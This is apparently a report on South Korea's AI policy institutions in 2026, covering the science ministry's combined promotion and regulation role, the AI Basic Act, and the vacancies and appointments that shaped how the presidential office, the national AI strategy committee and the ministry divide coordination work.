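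One ministry therefore funds AI companies, promotes their products and polices their conduct. One argument for this arrangement is that the officials who know the technology best work in the ministry's AI Policy Office. But the office's planning division has to support the industry and ensure safety at the same time, and Bae has openly favoured speed. In September 2026, after the head of the American company Anthropic proposed slowing the development of frontier AI, Bae wrote that South Korea could not risk slowing down, though he added that AI needs brakes that work. *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (안, 2026) also reports his promise to continue the "institutional preparation" for implementing the AI Basic Act. The ministry was therefore still building its system of enforcement almost eight months after the Act took effect.

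Article 12 provides the legal basis for the AI Safety Institute, which the OECD describes as a specialised body for protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. The Act places the institute in the chapter on policy institutions, next to an AI Policy Center, and covers investigations and fines elsewhere. The institute's natural role is to supply safety expertise that the ministry can use when making decisions about companies.

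Some powers belong to bodies other than the science ministry. The National Intelligence Service deals with AI threats to national security. The Action Plan limits the agency's role in the private sector to helping when the responsible ministry asks. In the public sector, it can act on AI systems only where they affect national security, and it must work with the ministries concerned. The science ministry leads on security for private companies. In May 2026 it presented a plan for emergency responses and software fixes, partly out of concern that Anthropic's Mythos model could defeat existing defences.

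By the end of 2027, the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, is to set out safeguards against leaks from high-impact AI trained on personal data. A hospital's diagnostic system, for instance, could fall under the science ministry's rules because it affects patients and under the commission's because it involves their records. By the end of 2026, the two bodies are also to write joint measures against the risks of AI agents, such as misuse of their access rights.

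Individual ministries can add further rules in their own fields. To keep these rules consistent, the committee adopted a framework for AI legislation at its third plenary meeting on 6 November 2026 (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). Ministries still draft and administer their own laws, but they are to take the AI Basic Act as their starting point when they write or amend them. Ha, who chaired the meeting, said the aim was to make the rules predictable for companies and reassuring for the public (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

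## Filling the posts: the vacancies of 2026 and the division of work since

Ha had been back in government for about two months when he chaired the committee in November 2026. He and Lim Moon-yeong, the first standing vice chair, had left in the spring to run for the National Assembly. For nearly four months, Bae was the only one of the three top AI officials still in office.

### Two candidates for the National Assembly

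President Lee approved Ha's resignation as AI secretary on 28 April 2026, less than eleven months after appointing him. The next day, the ruling Democratic Party announced that Ha would stand in a by-election in Busan, Digital Today reported. Lim left on 6 May to run for the same party in Gwangju. The by-elections took place on 3 June. Lim won, according to 장 (2026), in *[단독] AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다*, and Ha lost, according to Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*.

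An official at a cloud company told Digital Today that Ha's decision was "extremely bewildering", since the homegrown foundation model and the national computing centre were unfinished. Others thought Ha might achieve more by writing laws than as a presidential aide, and the AI secretary's post did have limits.

The search for successors lasted all summer. On 17 June 장 reported that the presidential office had almost decided on Lee Ki-hyuk, who ran Amazon Web Services' work with Korean start-ups, as AI secretary. The same report named Ha as the likely minister for small businesses and Park Tae-woong, a subcommittee head, as Lim's likely replacement. None of these appointments happened. One objection to Lee Ki-hyuk was that a manager from a foreign cloud company would be an awkward choice for a government promoting sovereign AI, but there is no public evidence that this stopped his appointment.

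### Bae's second job

On 14 May the committee announced that Bae would also serve as standing vice chair. That day he chaired the eighteenth meeting of the steering committee, which had met about every two weeks since September 2025. Digital Today reported that the steering committee would keep to that schedule.

The meeting reviewed what each ministry had done under the Action Plan in the first quarter, so Bae was leading a review in which his own ministry had the most to account for. The committee also decided to check AI spending across the government, including his ministry's, for overlapping projects. The published account gives no completion figures, so outsiders have little basis for judging the review, though there is no evidence that Bae was lenient with his own staff.

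Ha later credited Bae with keeping the committee's work going, the news site iNews24 reported. But when Ha took over, ZDNet Korea wrote that the committee's number-two seat had been vacant since May. The 2025 decree had made the civilian vice chair's job full-time, and a minister with a department to run could not do it full-time.

### What slowed down and what did not

The science ministry's own programmes continued, including AI for Everyone and the national computing centre. Even 박, whose 6 August article warned that the country's AI drive was losing momentum, acknowledged this.

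Two larger meetings did stop:

- The full committee did not meet between 25 February and 6 November.
- The chief AI officer council, which the AI secretary chairs, did not meet for about nine months before 2 October.

The vacancies probably prolonged both gaps between meetings, but they did not start them. The council had already gone almost four months without a meeting when Ha resigned. The full committee had not met for ten weeks when Lim left, and it took another two months to meet after Ha arrived.

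The full committee also took until November to adopt the framework for AI legislation, which the steering committee had discussed on 14 May. 조 quotes Ha as saying that members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 AI bills, at more than four times the monthly rate of the previous Assembly. Lawmakers were therefore writing AI bills for months without the guidance meant to keep the bills consistent. The committee's June deadline for the data governance plan also fell in this period.

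The complaints from industry were broader and harder to check. In August 박 cited unnamed people in companies and universities who worried about the lack of leadership, and reported that policy and overseas projects were in difficulty. In a September column, 박 (2026), in *[ET톡] 국가인공지능'성과'위원회*, wrote that the government's AI drive had clearly faltered, and cited progress on Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Those models show how fast foreign companies were moving, but they are not evidence that a Korean programme was late. ZDNet Korea also referred to delayed strategy tasks without naming any.

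During the vacancies, experts at a round table on 28 May still judged the government's first year of AI policy favourably, according to 박 (2026), in *[AI 정책 좌담회]중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야*. They wanted the next four years to extend the benefits beyond large companies and memory-chip makers to smaller firms.

Programmes with their own staff and budgets seem to have run well without the two men, but work that required someone to bring ministries together has gone less well. One industry official had predicted this in the spring, telling Digital Today that Bae could not fully replace the AI secretary within the structure of government.

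### The appointments of 30 August

On 30 August the presidential office named Lee Hae-min as AI secretary and Ha as standing vice chair. Lee Hae-min had worked at Google for many years before becoming a lawmaker for the Rebuilding Korea Party, a smaller party. In the National Assembly she worked on the AI Basic Act and the law on AI data centres, and she gave up her seat to become AI secretary.

Ha came back at a higher rank. The standing vice chair is a minister-level post, according to Nam, while the AI secretary ranks with a vice minister. Ha therefore outranks his successor as AI secretary, and Bae, as deputy prime minister, outranks them both.

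Kang, the president's chief of staff, said that Ha was a recognised expert who had helped launch the committee and knew its work well. The presidential office expected him to start without a period of adjustment, 장 reported. Three weeks earlier, 박 had written that Ha was still a leading candidate despite complaints about "revolving door" appointments, the Korean term for moving the same insiders from post to post. Kang said the office had considered a range of people and chosen on ability.

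Both sides were responding to the fact that Ha had helped design the policy he would now oversee. That experience saves time but makes him less likely to question the policy's premises. Lee Hae-min is more of an outsider, since she comes from another party and from a foreign company.

Most published reactions were positive, but three of the six people ZDNet Korea quoted sat on the committee's own subcommittees. One of them, Yoon Dae-gyun of Ajou University, called the line-up the best possible but regretted that it had come so late. An industry source quoted by 장 worried that the National Assembly was losing one of its few AI specialists just as the AI Basic Act needed follow-up laws.

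### Two accounts of who does what

The division of work that 장 described, in which the presidential office coordinates, the committee plans and the ministry carries out policy, was a reporter's analysis of how the three officials would probably work. Kang's remarks in the same article are about Ha's qualifications, not the division of work.

Ha gave a different account of who coordinates the next day. Jie (2026) reports in *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push* that the presidential office would focus on long-term planning and on monitoring how policy was carried out. iNews24, covering the same press conference, quotes Ha as saying that the committee would set strategy and settle disputes between ministries.

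| Task | 장's account | Ha's account | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term strategy | Committee | Presidential office for long-term planning, committee for strategy | Committee |
| Coordinating ministries | Presidential office | Committee | Committee, and the science minister as deputy prime minister |
| Checking results | Not assigned | Presidential office and committee | Committee |

The law is closer to Ha's account, because the 2025 decree puts the committee in charge of coordination. The science ministry's role is the clearest, since it already runs the programmes.

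In practice all three officials coordinate AI policy: Ha through the committee, Lee Hae-min through the chief AI officer council and Bae through the ministers' meeting.

### Three "control towers"

Officials and reporters often use the phrase "control tower" for the office that is supposed to direct AI policy, but they do not all mean the same office:

- Bae used it for the committee on 14 May, when he was starting to run it, Digital Today reported.
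- Lee Hae-min used it on 30 August for the role she would play as AI secretary, in a Facebook post quoted by 장.
- Ha called the committee the "top control tower" of AI policy in his inaugural speech on 31 August, according to iNews24.
- 장 used it for all three together, the only one of these uses that includes the science ministry.

Each of the three officials gave the title to the office he or she was taking over. The committee has the strongest legal claim to the title because it has the power to decide national AI policy, though it depends on ministries to follow its decisions.

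### Where the work overlaps

장 reported that people in the industry were watching how the three would share control. If the division of responsibilities stayed unclear, several offices might review the same project and each decision might take more steps. The science ministry's role would shrink if the committee got involved in the details of programmes, or if the presidential office tried to run individual policies.

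The committee soon became involved in one of the ministry's most important programmes, the homegrown foundation model project. At his first press conference, Ha said the government should review whether the project was still viable and still served its original purpose. On 8 September he said both rounds of evaluation so far had shortcomings. According to *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"* (안, 2026), he promised that the ministry and the committee's experts would together improve the evaluation methods, the criteria and the way the project runs.

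There is a good case for this, because the ministry would otherwise be the main judge of its own project. But it also makes the division between strategy and execution less clear. If the next round goes badly, the ministry and the committee could each blame the other for the criteria.

The "three megaprojects", which are large investments in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines), involve even more offices. Ministries do the work, but the presidential office also created the post of aide for megaprojects, a provisional title. It gave the job to Lee Won-ju, who had led energy transition policy at the climate and energy ministry. Jang thought this would free Lee Hae-min to concentrate on technology policy and coordination. Ha, at the committee, also promised to check personally whether the megaprojects led to real business and investment.

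The new aide may also ease 정's worry that AI will crowd out the rest of the AI secretary's work. 장 similarly doubted whether someone known for AI and online platforms could coordinate fields such as biotechnology and energy. Moving large energy and industrial projects to another aide reduces the secretary's workload, but it does not directly help population policy or basic research.

### Ha's plans for the committee

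Ha set three aims in his inaugural speech: to make the country one of the top three AI powers by pooling its resources, to spread AI through industry and public services, and to give everyone access to its benefits. At the committee's first anniversary, he promised results that people would notice in everyday tasks such as dealing with taxes and official requests (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*).

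He supported homegrown models partly for security reasons. Nam reports that he cited an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June as a sign that South Korea could lose access to the best foreign models at any time.

He also wanted the industry to eventually manage without state support, and saw AI for Everyone as the first step. In the plan 안 describes, data from users of the free services would improve the models, and better models would attract more users. Once enough users were willing to pay, the government could withdraw.

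The difficulty is getting people to use the services. Park Kyu-byung, head of the AI company Tunib and an admirer of Ha, told ZDNet Korea that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already account for most everyday use of AI. He thought Korean services would find it hard to enter the market.

Ha planned to reorganise the committee around projects with clear results instead of its subcommittees. 박 reported that the November plenary set up seven new task forces, which fits that plan.

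### The division of work since September

Kim Yong-beom, the presidential chief of staff for policy and the AI secretary's superior, resigned in September after criticism of several economic policies, including the introduction of high-risk investment funds. On 1 October the president replaced him with Ha Joon-kyung, the senior secretary for economic growth, according to Yi (2026), in *President appoints economic growth secretary as new policy chief*. Lee Hae-min, the AI secretary, had been in the job for one month.

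The committee and the ministry both opposed slowing the development of advanced AI. Ha held a seminar on the question on 1 October, and the Electronic Times reported that the committee rejected a slowdown and proposed stronger testing and control instead. Bae had taken much the same position in September.

The next day Lee Hae-min chaired the chief AI officer council for the first time. She had expanded it from 28 agencies to 42, and 13 heads of the committee's subcommittees, special committees and task forces also attended. According to 박, the agenda included the committee's framework for AI legislation, the science ministry's preparations for AI for Everyone and the interior ministry's work on sharing data across government.

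The legislative framework is the best example so far of the offices working in sequence. The steering committee discussed it under Bae in May, Lee Hae-min took it to the ministries' AI officers in October, and the full committee adopted it in November with Ha in the chair. Under the framework, ministries are to amend existing laws, including the AI Basic Act, before proposing new ones, ZDNet Korea reported. Defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover, will instead get separate legislation.

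The three offices seem to have had no public dispute by then. But the framework was a fairly easy test, because it did not require any of them to give up money or a programme. The revision of the foundation model project will be harder, since the science ministry would have to share decisions it has so far made itself.
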